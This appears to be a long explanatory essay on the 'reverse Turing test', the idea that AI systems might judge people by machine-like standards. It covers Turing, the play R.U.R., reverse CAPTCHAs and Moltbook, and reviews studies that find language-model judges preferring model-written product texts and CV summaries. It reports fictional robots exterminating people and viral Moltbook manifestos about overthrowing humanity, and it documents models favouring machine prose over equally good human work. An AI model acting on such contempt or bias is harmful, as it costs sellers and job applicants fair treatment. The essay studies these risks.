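# The reverse Turing test: whether machines might judge people for not behaving like machines

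## What a reverse Turing test is, and what the hypothesis claims

In the Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to work out whether the other party is a person or a machine. The machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. In a reverse Turing test, the party being tested passes if it is a machine and fails if it is a person. The phrase has other meanings, but a worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is based on this one.

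The hypothesis is that AI systems might come to judge people by machine-like standards, which machines ordinarily meet and people ordinarily do not, and might treat people worse for falling short. Such standards would include very high speed, unbroken consistency, and the prose style of a language model, a system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer and act on requests. Machines would not need feelings about anybody for this to happen, since a payroll program with badly chosen thresholds could make part of the hypothesis true.

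### Turing's game, and the man who plays the machine

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, reads their typewritten answers and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right answer after five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported a pass in 2025, later than he expected. It treats the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

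Turing anticipated the objection that the game is unfair to the machine, which has to imitate a person while the person never has to imitate a machine. He wrote that a man who tried to do so would do very badly and "would be given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic." Similarly, a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose for that reason alone. Turing called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not apply to a machine that played the game well. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that passing is a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, so failing does not show that a machine lacks intelligence.

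In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. If the player is the machine, the delay and the error are presumably deliberate, since it has to fake the failings that would give the man away.

Turing's interrogator uses the man's slowness at sums only as a clue to what he is, and does not think less of him for it. Turing wrote that he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, "nor to penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane". The hypothesis is about what happens when the man's slowness counts against him.

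The question of whether humans rank above machines was in the background of Turing's game from the start. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reads the game as his half-serious challenge to critics who were sure that humans were superior to everything else in nature, and cites a letter in which he called intelligent machines "another species of the thinking genus". Still, the judge in his game is a human, and the standard for passing is human conversation.

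### One phrase, several tests

Writers have used "reverse Turing test" for almost any change to that arrangement. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2017), in *The Meta-Turing Test*, separates two uses. In one, a person poses as a computer and hopes that the judge, also a person, will be taken in, which is the role Turing expected a man to play badly. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) connects this use with a software technique known as the Wizard of Oz, in which a developer pretends to be the computer in order to learn what users want from it. (The same paper records a version in which the judge has to pick out the human rather than the machine. With two players that comes to the same thing, as the paper more or less admits.)

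Walsh also uses the term for the CAPTCHA, the online puzzle with which a computer decides whether a visitor is human. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the test is called "reverse" because a machine has taken over the interrogator's role. Watt's inverted Turing test of 1996 also makes a machine the judge. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, found that even simple AI judges beat human judges at telling AI responses from human ones. A CAPTCHA still admits humans and rejects visitors who look like machines. Only the reverse CAPTCHA, a challenge that developers build to admit software agents and keep people out, reverses both the judge and who passes.

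The legal scholar Brett Frischmann uses the term differently, for a test of whether people have become machine-like, and he worries about those who pass. In *Reverse Turing Tests*, Danaher (2016) sets out Frischmann's four candidate criteria: computation, random number generation, common sense, and rationality in the economist's sense.

Sejnowski uses the term differently. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) summarises his mirror hypothesis as the idea that a chatbot may simply reflect the intelligence of whoever is talking to it, so the conversation could be used to evaluate the questioner's intelligence or personality. Here the person is the one being assessed, but by ordinary human standards, so a dull questioner would do badly.

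*The Reverse Turing Test*, an article on a recruitment trade site, is the popular statement closest to the hypothesis. It describes a job interview in which a human applicant has to convince robot recruiters that he is a robot, and it predicts that masters and slaves will have changed places by then. This rhetorical forecast conflates a hiring standard that favours machines with the subjection of people to them, though one may occur without the other.

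### Radius and QT-1

The idea is older than both its name and the electronic computer. In Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in Czech in 1920 and in Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version in 1923, a factory makes artificial workers. Its manager, Domin, explains that young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, saw that humans feel happy, play the piano and like going for a walk, and judged all this "unnecessary" for weaving or counting. Rossum left out whatever did not help with the work.

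Ten years later a Robot named Radius refuses to work for Domin's wife, Helena. He tells her that people are not as strong or as skilful as the Robots, and that they only talk and give orders. He ends by saying, "You do unnecessary things." Domin used the word "unnecessary" when describing Rossum's design, so Radius is judging people by a specification that a human engineer wrote for the Robots.

The Robots then issue a manifesto that calls man their parasite and orders his extermination. They kill everyone at the factory except Alquist, the head of works, who is the only human to pass their reverse Turing test. He has spent his time in mason's overalls with lime on his hands, and when one Robot protests that he is a man, Radius replies, "He works with his hands like the Robots."

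But the play also offers other explanations for the revolt. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, blames his own secret changes to a few hundred Robots, which he made more human because Helena hoped they would then hate people less. His colleague Busman blames the sheer number of Robots. Radius says that he wants to be master over people, and in the epilogue he defends the massacre by citing history: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." If he is right about his own motives, the Robots kill because they have come to resemble people, and their talk of strength and skill is an excuse. A modern version of the hypothesis has the same difficulty, because a system that learned from human writing and showed contempt for weakness might well have picked up that contempt from the writing.

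In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason" (1941), the robot QT-1 has about as low an opinion of people as Radius does, but it leaves them alive. QT-1, which is on a space station, will not believe that the two engineers in front of it belong to the species that made it. *April 22, 1997* (1997), an essay on the story, quotes its reasons: human beings are "soft and flabby" and "makeshift". The course notes *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* give the principle behind the inference, that a lesser being could not reasonably have created the robot, which regards itself as "a finished product". People did build QT-1, and their frailty is no evidence that they could not have. The robot also tells the two men that they are "inferior creatures" for whom it feels a sort of affection. The notes attribute this affection to the Laws of Robotics, the built-in rules that forbid Asimov's robots to harm people.

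### Four steps and three forms

Put as an argument, the hypothesis needs four things to hold:

1. **Standard.** There is a criterion that machines ordinarily meet and people ordinarily do not.
2. **Application.** A system measures people against that criterion and can tell when they fall short.
3. **Lower valuation.** Falling short lowers the system's rating of the person, or of the person's work.
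4. **Power to penalise.** The low rating costs the person something, whether a job, a sale or, at the extreme, their life.

Turing's interrogator only applies a standard. QT-1 also values people less, but the Laws of Robotics prevent it from harming them. Radius does harm people, using firearms that they had given the Robots, who outnumber them by at least a thousand to one.

How hard it is to establish the steps depends on which of three claims is at stake.

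The weak form is that AI systems score people by machine-like standards that other people chose. Suppose a warehouse manager sets a target pace that only a robot can sustain, and a program flags every worker who falls below it. The manager chooses the target and decides what happens to workers who miss it, while the program only measures them. The program values a worker less only in the sense that it records a lower score. This form of the hypothesis doesn't depend on what the program is like inside, and the manager can fix the problem by changing the target.

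In the middle form, systems disadvantage people for human traits without anyone telling them to. The natural place to look for this is in judge models, which are language models used to score, rank or choose between people or pieces of work. An employer might ask one to pick the stronger of two cover letters, give no instruction about style, and find that it keeps picking the letter that a language model wrote. If this preference exists, it came from training and nobody chose it. The employer still holds the power over applicants, but may not know that the model has the preference. This form is probably the easiest to test, because a researcher can give a judge model thousands of pairs and count how often it picks the machine-written one.

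The strong form of the hypothesis is that powerful systems would deny people moral standing, or harm them, because they fall short of the systems' standard. Moral standing is the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Each step of this form requires more than in the weaker form. The standard has to concern whose interests count, not just whose letter is better. The system has to give the low rating to the person and not just to something the person made. It also needs power of its own, or at least power that its operators cannot easily take back.

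Evidence for one form of the hypothesis mostly doesn't support the next. A firm's absurd typing-speed target shows what the firm values. A judge model that preferred machine-written prose would be more interesting, because it would show that training can produce a machine-like standard nobody asked for, and the strong form needs something like that. But it wouldn't show whether any system would go on to draw conclusions about whose interests matter.

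### Worse work, or work unlike a machine's

The hypothesis concerns cases such as a translator who loses work because the translation does not read like a machine's. If an employer turns down a translation because it is late and full of errors, that is ordinary competition, even though a machine may have done better. The two cases can look identical from the outside.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose that a judge's score *S* depends on the quality *Q* of a piece of work and on its resemblance *R* to what a machine would produce, with weights *a* and *b*:

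*S* = *aQ* + *bR*

The gap between a machine's score and a person's is then *a* times the difference in quality plus *b* times the difference in resemblance. If the machine's work is better, it can score higher even when *b* = 0, meaning that the judge responds only to quality. When the two pieces are equally good, the quality term is zero and any gap must come from the resemblance term. Researchers can therefore separate the two explanations only by comparing work of equal quality, either by matching the pieces beforehand or by adjusting for quality afterwards.

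The same control matters when the person and the machine get equal scores. If both weights are 1, a person's work with quality 8 and resemblance 0 scores 8, and so does a machine's work with quality 7 and resemblance 1. The judge looks fair, but the machine's point for resemblance has cancelled the person's whole advantage in quality. Real scoring will be messier than a weighted sum, but the confusion this example illustrates is common enough.

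Matching for quality is hard because somebody has to judge that two pieces are equally good. Human raters may themselves be biased for or against machine prose, so if they disagree with the model, either could be at fault. One way around this is to change only the wording of a text, for instance by rewriting a CV in a language model's style while keeping the facts about the candidate the same. This works for an accountant's CV but less well for a copywriter's, because employers hire copywriters partly for how they write.

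Holding quality equal while varying the trait can fail when the trait is speed. For an ambulance dispatcher, a fast answer is a large part of a good one, so speed can't be varied without changing quality. The remaining test is whether the job needs speed. Turing's example of a man losing a race against an aeroplane makes this point, because the race measures a real difference that has no bearing on thought. A response time that keeps patients alive is a fair demand even if machines meet it more easily, but imposing it on a clerk whose letters nobody is waiting for penalises him for not being a machine.

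The strong form does not set a specific task on which people must match a machine. Someone who loses to a computer at arithmetic is worse at arithmetic, but this implies nothing about whether their interests count unless moral standing depends on skill at arithmetic or something like it.

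## Whether a machine can tell a person from a machine

A system that penalised people for being people would first have to recognise them. A program that flags slow workers doesn't have to, because it only measures time. A judge model that preferred model-written text would also mark people down without identifying who was a person. Chatbots have so far been bad at telling people from machines in conversation, and the puzzles that developers built to keep people out mostly detect whether a visitor has software available.

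### The machine in the judge's chair

The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). To pass it, a machine judge must tell a person from a machine whenever a human judge could, and must fail to do so when the machine is good enough to pass an ordinary Turing test.

Watt included the requirement to fail because he wanted to know whether a machine judges as people do, rather than whether it judges correctly. A judge that identified every machine, including those that fool people, would not pass.

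*Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998), the thesis behind the article, explains why the judge's role is the revealing one. People decide whether something has a mind by using common-sense psychology, the natural ability they use from childhood to think about their own and other people's minds. Turing's interrogator relies on it throughout the game. Watt thought that it made interrogators unreliable, because people ascribe minds to almost anything, and more readily the more it resembles them. An ordinary Turing test therefore reveals a good deal about the interrogator. A machine that took the interrogator's place and ascribed minds as people do, mistakes included, would be displaying this ability itself.

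Watt argued that a program could easily fake only half of this result. Any program can fail to tell people from machines by guessing at random, but he thought that succeeding where people succeed would take the same background knowledge and skill as passing the ordinary Turing test.

The psychologist Robert French disagreed, and his survey *The Turing Test* (2000) summarises his counterexample. It uses questions about associations that people have but could not easily explain. For example, respondents rate from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a start-up computer company, and as the name of air-filled bags that you tie to your feet to cross a swamp. The interrogator collects answers from a sample of the population beforehand, puts the same questions to both players, and labels the one whose answers are closer to the average as human. A program can do this by subtraction,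 so French argued that it would pass Watt's test without any grasp of minds.

If French is right, success at the inverted test is weak evidence of understanding. That gives Watt's critics some support, but it should not reassure anyone worried about the hypothesis, because a system could pick people out by a statistical profile without understanding them.

### Chatbots as judges

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi and colleagues (2024) had two now long-outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judge transcripts of Turing tests. In each transcript, a human interrogator questioned a witness, and the models had to say whether the witness was a person or a machine. A group of people did the same task. The researchers called these people displaced judges because they read the conversations without taking part.

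Both the models and the displaced judges were right less often than the live interrogators had been, and their overall accuracy was below chance. If most of the witnesses are machines, a judge who nearly always answers "human" will usually be wrong, so accuracy below chance does not necessarily mean that a judge mistakes signs of a machine for signs of a human and vice versa. Still, people who held the conversations could draw distinctions that GPT-4 could not, so GPT-4 fell short of Watt's standard.

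Both models and the displaced judges also judged the best-performing GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The most likely reason is that they could not press a witness on a strange answer, as the live interrogator could. They had to go by tone, which a model with good instructions can imitate well. The people had no such instructions and may have come across as curt or odd. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, since it sets the most successful GPT-4 witness against people in general.

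Live questioning may matter less than this suggests. Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist then at UC San Diego, and his co-authors repeated both kinds of test in 2025 and found that displaced judges did about as well as live ones. The models still did significantly worse than people. But human judges now get it wrong even when they can ask questions live. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* (2026) describes tests in which an interrogator chats with a person and a model at once and has to pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators picked it 73 per cent of the time. Jones says that with the right prompts, a model can show the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" of a human.

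In the transcript studies, the models relied on questions asked by someone else. A 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, by four researchers at Université Paris Cité, let chatbots ask their own. Its preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, lists seven interrogators: ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2.1, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions before giving a verdict and explaining it.

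The partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, each chatbot played twice. The first time it had a short instruction to behave like a person, and the second time a detailed character to play, a 21-year-old runner who enjoys the jazz trumpet and may make typing mistakes. Claude at first refused to pose as a human, but agreed once the researchers explained that it was for a study. With seven interrogators, there were 98 checks of machines (7 × 7 × 2) and 140 of volunteers (7 × 20), for the preprint's total of 238.

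In those 98 checks, the interrogators correctly identified a machine three times. All three machines had only the short instruction, and the interrogators recognized them by their neat, structured answers. The runner's character removed the neatness and cut the average answer to 39 words, compared with 38 for the volunteers. On average, the interrogators gave machines a 0.88 probability of being human and people 0.78.

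The arithmetic also implies that each chatbot questioned copies of itself, in 14 of the 98 checks. Watt would have ruled this out, because a judge has special access to a system identical to itself. If the chatbots had such an advantage, it helped them very little.

Their questions probably did not help. The most common themes were feelings (14 per cent of questions), memory (13 per cent) and behaviour (11 per cent), and they most often based their verdicts on whether the partner's personality and emotions seemed authentic. A made-up character supplies all of these things. French's question about swamp shoes might have worked better, though a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may well have absorbed many of the associations he was counting on.

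The order of the two averages matters more to the hypothesis than the number of detections. The chatbots seemed more human on average than the volunteers, so an operator who used these scores to treat partners worse the more human they seemed would, on average, have treated the chatbots worse. The study had few volunteers, and newer models have replaced all seven interrogators. But newer models can also play the runner, so it is not obvious whether interrogators or runners have improved more.

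A machine judge need not be a chatbot holding an interview. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested simple AI judges, which outperformed people, and detectors of AI-written text work on different principles from both. Machines may also find the task easier when the person has to pretend to be a machine. Live Science's *'Reverse Turing test' asks AI agents to spot a human imposter* describes a staged video in which AI programs play historical figures on a train, including Cleopatra and Genghis Khan, and have to find the one human among them, which they do easily. The video is only an anecdote, but it fits Turing's expectation that a man would do badly at pretending to be a machine.

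### Puzzles that keep people out

A reverse CAPTCHA skips the conversation and sets a task that software can do and an unaided person cannot. Browser Use, a company whose product lets AI agents operate web browsers, tried one for signing up new users. Its engineer Luka Secilmis, in *Prove You Are a Robot*, describes the steps:

1. The system picks a type of maths problem, the numbers to go in it and a language, all at random.
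2. It spells out every number in that language.
3. It garbles the text by alternating capitals and small letters, inserting stray symbols and breaking up the spacing.
4. The agent has to send back the answer before the challenge expires.

His example begins `TwO tRaInS wAn/ Al_E mIlE\s ApArT`. The numbers are in Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary, and "wan ale" here means a hundred. In plain English, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until the trains meet. How far does the bird fly?

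The slow method is to add up an infinite series of ever shorter flights. The quick one is to work out how long the trains take to meet:

*t* = *d* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂) = 100 / 118 ≈ 0.847 hours

The bird is in the air for all of that time, so it covers:

116 × 100 / 118 = 11,600 / 118 ≈ 98.31 miles

The garbling, the Toki Pona and the time limit keep ordinary visitors out, rather than the mathematics. As Secilmis tells it, the physicist Max Born once put this puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann at a party, and von Neumann answered at once by summing the series. Visitors who fail can still sign up in the usual way.

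Clawptcha relies on speed and precision. One challenge shows a button that the visitor must click within 100 milliseconds. People take about 250 on average, according to the vendor. Another asks for a click within one millisecond of a timer reaching 5 seconds. A third allows one second for five rounds of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a code of fixed length. Each round uses the result of the one before, so nobody can work them out in advance.

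The vendor advertises pass rates of 99.97 per cent for bots and 0.01 per cent for people, without saying who took the tests or how many took part. The time limits probably distinguish software from people answering by hand, but they don't distinguish AI from people. A language model often needs more than 100 milliseconds just to begin its answer, so an AI agent would pass by running a short script, and a person can run the same script. One of Clawptcha's own code samples fetches a number to factorise and sends back 7 and 43, which a patient schoolchild could work out without a script.

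A rival product, BOTCHA, combines the two approaches. By default, it requires an agent to produce five SHA-256 codes in half a second and to answer three reasoning questions that supposedly only a language model can handle. An agent that passes receives an hour's access and a link that its human owner can click to get in too.

A general weakness of these tests is that a person can pass them by using a machine, either by pasting the garbled question about trains into a chatbot or by leaving the whole sign-up to an agent. The tests detect whether someone has access to a machine, not whether they are one. If an employer or a marketplace did use such a test to shut people out, it would be excluding people who don't have the software. That would be unfair, but it would not be discrimination against humans as such.

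Browser Use had retired its puzzle by August 2026. The notice gives no reason beyond recommending a simpler method, in which the user creates an API key (a secret code that ties requests to an account) and gives it to the agent. The key identifies which account to charge, so for billing it hardly matters whether a person or a program is typing.

### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents, which people were supposed to watch but not join, though people joined anyway. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him post as any agent on the site. Nagli said there was no way to verify whether a post had been written by an agent or by a person posing as one. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents,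 but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

A person could get in without imitating a machine, because an agent's owner could tell it what to post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, thought the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a human had chosen.

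This matters because some of Moltbook's most famous posts seemed to confirm the hypothesis. They included posts about overthrowing humans and manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. If people wrote those posts or told agents to write them, the posts are evidence of what people find entertaining. Even without human help, they would be poor evidence that agents feel contempt for people. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, pointed out that the models had trained on Reddit posts and had absorbed much of the science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook would produce a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

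### Timing, logs and credentials

Perhaps a system should identify people by when and how an account acts, rather than by conversation. Li (2026) tried this in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Many of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes an agent on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. An owner who steps in with an instruction breaks this cycle. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

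Suppose one account leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first scores about 0.2 and the second well over 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and scores above 1 as a sign that a human was prompting it.

Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent leaned towards autonomy, 36.8 per cent leaned towards human prompting, and 36.7 per cent fell in between. The method therefore gave a clear reading for fewer than a quarter of the 22,020 agents in the data. Some of those readings rest on only two gaps between posts, which is little evidence.

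A security breach accidentally provided a better check. It took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. That is what one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of an attentive owner.

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the timing of the posts can't establish that. Of six viral phenomena, three began with accounts whose timing was irregular, one with an account whose timing was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. No clearly autonomous agent started any of them, which is a good reason not to cite the manifestos as evidence of machine hostility.

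Timing would also be easy to fake once anything depended on it. A person can schedule posts for every four hours, and a developer can make an agent's cycle irregular. Even an accurate reading shows only whether somebody was directing the agent, since the model may have written every word either way.

Credentials are harder to fake. The Paris researchers recommend adding cryptographic signatures and human oversight to AI detectors, and BOTCHA already offers signatures. An agent's operator registers a public key, the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. Other signed records can specify who authorised the agent, what it may do and until when. Signatures are far better than puzzles for tying a request to an account, but they only prove that the signer has the key, and a person who has it can sign just as well as the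 agent can. BOTCHA will also sell an agent a pass for a tenth of a cent without requiring it to solve a puzzle.

A credential can be better evidence that someone is human when an institution that has met the person backs it. A passport office or a bank has already established that certain names belong to human beings, so a system that can read its records doesn't need to work out for itself who is human. Similarly, a warehouse program can identify which of its entries are people because the personnel department entered them. The interrogators' failure in Paris is therefore reassuring mainly in the case of anonymous strangers online.

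## Whether language models mark down human writing

The chatbots in the Paris study mistook nearly every machine for a person, but they could still have preferred the way machines write. The middle form of the hypothesis requires only that preference. Researchers have found it in language models given shopping, academic and hiring tasks, mostly in models from 2024 or earlier.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two things to buy or read. The two options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. The researchers adapted the design from a study in which Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. They varied the prose style instead of the name, and did not tell the models who had written each description.

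### Products, papers and films

The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human descriptions were the shop's own text, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote the rival descriptions and then made the choices: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The researchers tried to give the models the same facts that the human writers had. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For each paper, the models received everything except the abstract. They also had to match the length of the human abstract, because they otherwise wrote two or three times as much. For each film, they received only the title and year, so their summaries depended on what they had learned about the plot in training. The film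 comparison is therefore the loosest of the three, since the human and model summaries may differ in content as well as style.

The models had to recommend an item, not judge which text was better. *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, includes the prompts. In the shopping prompt, a client wants a decision, and the model must pick one product even if the two are more or less identical. For the papers, the model had to decide which one belonged in a literature review. A model that keeps recommending the item with the model-written description is therefore treating prose style as evidence about the item itself.

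Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models favour a position. Llama chose whichever product came first 73 per cent of the time. With the orders swapped, this habit can't create a preference for model-written text, but it can hide one. Suppose that a model picks the first item in 80 per cent of cases regardless of content, and in the other 20 per cent chooses the model-written text nine times out of ten. Half of its automatic picks will land on the model-written text by chance, so the overall rate is:

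0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A preference of 90 per cent then looks like one of 58 per cent.

The models might have written better descriptions. To check, the researchers gave the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts to 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, who did not know which texts came from a model. The researchers counted as bias only how much more often the models chose the model-described item than the assistants did.

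| Item | Writer of the rival text | People choosing it (%) | Models choosing it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 | −1 |

The product result is striking because the models and the human assistants preferred different texts. On papers and films, both groups preferred GPT-4's writing, though to different degrees. The models chose GPT-4's abstracts 28 percentage points more often than an even split, and the assistants chose them 11 points more often, so good writing by human standards could account for about 11 of the 28 points.

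Six people per dataset is a very small baseline, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The scoring also probably exaggerated the gap. The assistants could say that they had no preference, and the 2024 version counted those answers as not choosing the model's text, but left out the models' own invalid answers. Of the assistants' 279 answers, 167 (60 per cent) favoured GPT-4's abstracts. Excluding the 24 undecided answers raises that to 167 of 255 (65 per cent). If the final figures treat undecided answers in the same way, the gap for papers is several percentage points too wide. The gap for products is too large for this to matter much.

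Another question is what "better" means when the reader is a machine. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a published letter, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that experts wrote most of the product texts and abstracts, since sellers often hire professionals and academics take trouble over abstracts. They accept that the result could be described as models communicating more effectively with other models than people do, but reply that this is the risk they were investigating and that describing it this way doesn't remove it. That seems right for the weak and middle forms, because a seller can lose a sale when a shopping assistant finds her prose less effective, whatever the preference is called.

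It is less clear that she has lost it because she is human. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be reacting to signs of race, class or nationality in some of the human texts, signs that model prose would lack. If so, the preference would be a familiar prejudice rather than a new one against people in general, and a fluent writer from a favoured group might escape it.

### Whether each model prefers its own prose

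Two different biases could produce these results. Each model might favour its own writing, in which case Llama would mark down human writing and GPT-4's alike. Or the models might all favour model-written prose in general, and only this second bias would amount to a machine-like standard.

Because the five writers were also the five judges, the data can separate the two. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and arranged them in a five-by-five grid for each type of item. Each row is a model that wrote, each column is a model that chose, and each cell holds the share of choices that went to the model's text over the human one. He then fitted this equation:

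*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every judge, *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general preference for model-written text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The term *γ* applies only when a model judges its own text, and measures the model's extra preference for it.

Every row and every column contains exactly one own-text cell, so the effects of writers and judges cancel out, and *γ* equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products this is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or just over one percentage point. For papers it is −0.010 and for films 0.054. For all three together it is 0.019, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.008 to 0.046.

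To see whether 0.019 could be chance, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as which writer's "self". Of the 120 possible pairings, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one. That is 14 per cent, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even with only five models, according to his simulations, the test would have detected a premium of 0.05 in 97 per cent of cases, but it could easily have missed one below about 0.03.

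All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. This gap of 41 to 59 percentage points is more than ten times the own-text premium.

Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the answer. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and its business is affected by whether one text can do well with every model. He used the original researchers' public counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

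Position bias could have misled Żatuchin, because it varies widely between cells. Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models' texts. But it had decided 72 per cent of the cases involving its own descriptions by position, against 26 per cent for the others, which pulled its own score towards an even split. When Żatuchin removed the items that a model had decided by position, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the others.

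Other experiments find that models favour their own text or text from related models. Żatuchin applied his test to a grid from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answering a question chose between a retrieved passage and a generated one, and got a premium of 0.148. But a generated passage tends to repeat claims the model would already make, so the premium may reflect agreement with the content rather than a preference for the prose. Żatuchin also cites work from 2026 in which judges from four model families scored texts from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no judge scored its own output. Preferences of that size would matter in a close contest between two models, but they are small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and a human copywriter.

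All five models in the grid date from 2024 or earlier. Some evidence on later systems comes from AI search engines. Wu and colleagues, whose results Żatuchin summarises, worked out rules describing the web content that engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer, and found that the engines shared 79 to 84 per cent of them. This supports the idea of a common taste, but it doesn't show whether pages written by people or by models would fit the rules better.

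### CVs

A preference in a hiring program may do more harm than one in a shopping assistant, because a person could miss out on a job rather than a seller losing one sale. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that real job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They removed the opening summary from each CV and had a model write a new one from the remaining work history, education and skills, keeping it within the normal length range of the human summaries. A judge model then picked the stronger of the two summaries without seeing the rest of the CV.

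Eight of the nine models they tried preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After adjustments for quality, the preference of the five strongest was between 67 and 82 per cent. These figures are easy to misread, because each is the difference between two rates. If a judge picks its own summary with probability *p*, the preference is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

For GPT-4o, the most biased model, 2*p* − 1 = 0.82, so *p* = 0.91, which means it would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about nine times in ten.

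Xu and colleagues' statistical adjustment for quality is debatable, because the features it uses, such as word count, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV, measure style at least as much as quality. The adjustment may therefore remove part of the preference it is supposed to isolate, and miss things that make a summary good but that these features don't measure. As a second check, they asked 18 people to compare pairs of summaries without knowing the source of each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to pick their own summaries even where the human readers had preferred the human one. The sample is again small, with three readers for each comparison, but the result is consistent with the one for product descriptions.

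They also tested the more ordinary case of an applicant who asks a model to polish an existing summary. The preference was generally weaker but remained, and for some models it still exceeded 90 per cent before the adjustment.

The figure that has attracted most attention comes from a simulation covering 24 occupations, in which candidates were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted if the model screening their CVs had also written their summaries. In each run, the model chose four of ten CVs for interview. Five had human summaries, and the other five were the same candidates with summaries by the model. An impartial screener would pick two of each on average. The disadvantage for human summaries was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. No employer took part, and the simulation compared candidates who differed only in their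 summaries. Real candidates usually differ in other ways too, and large differences in experience would presumably outweigh the effect of style.

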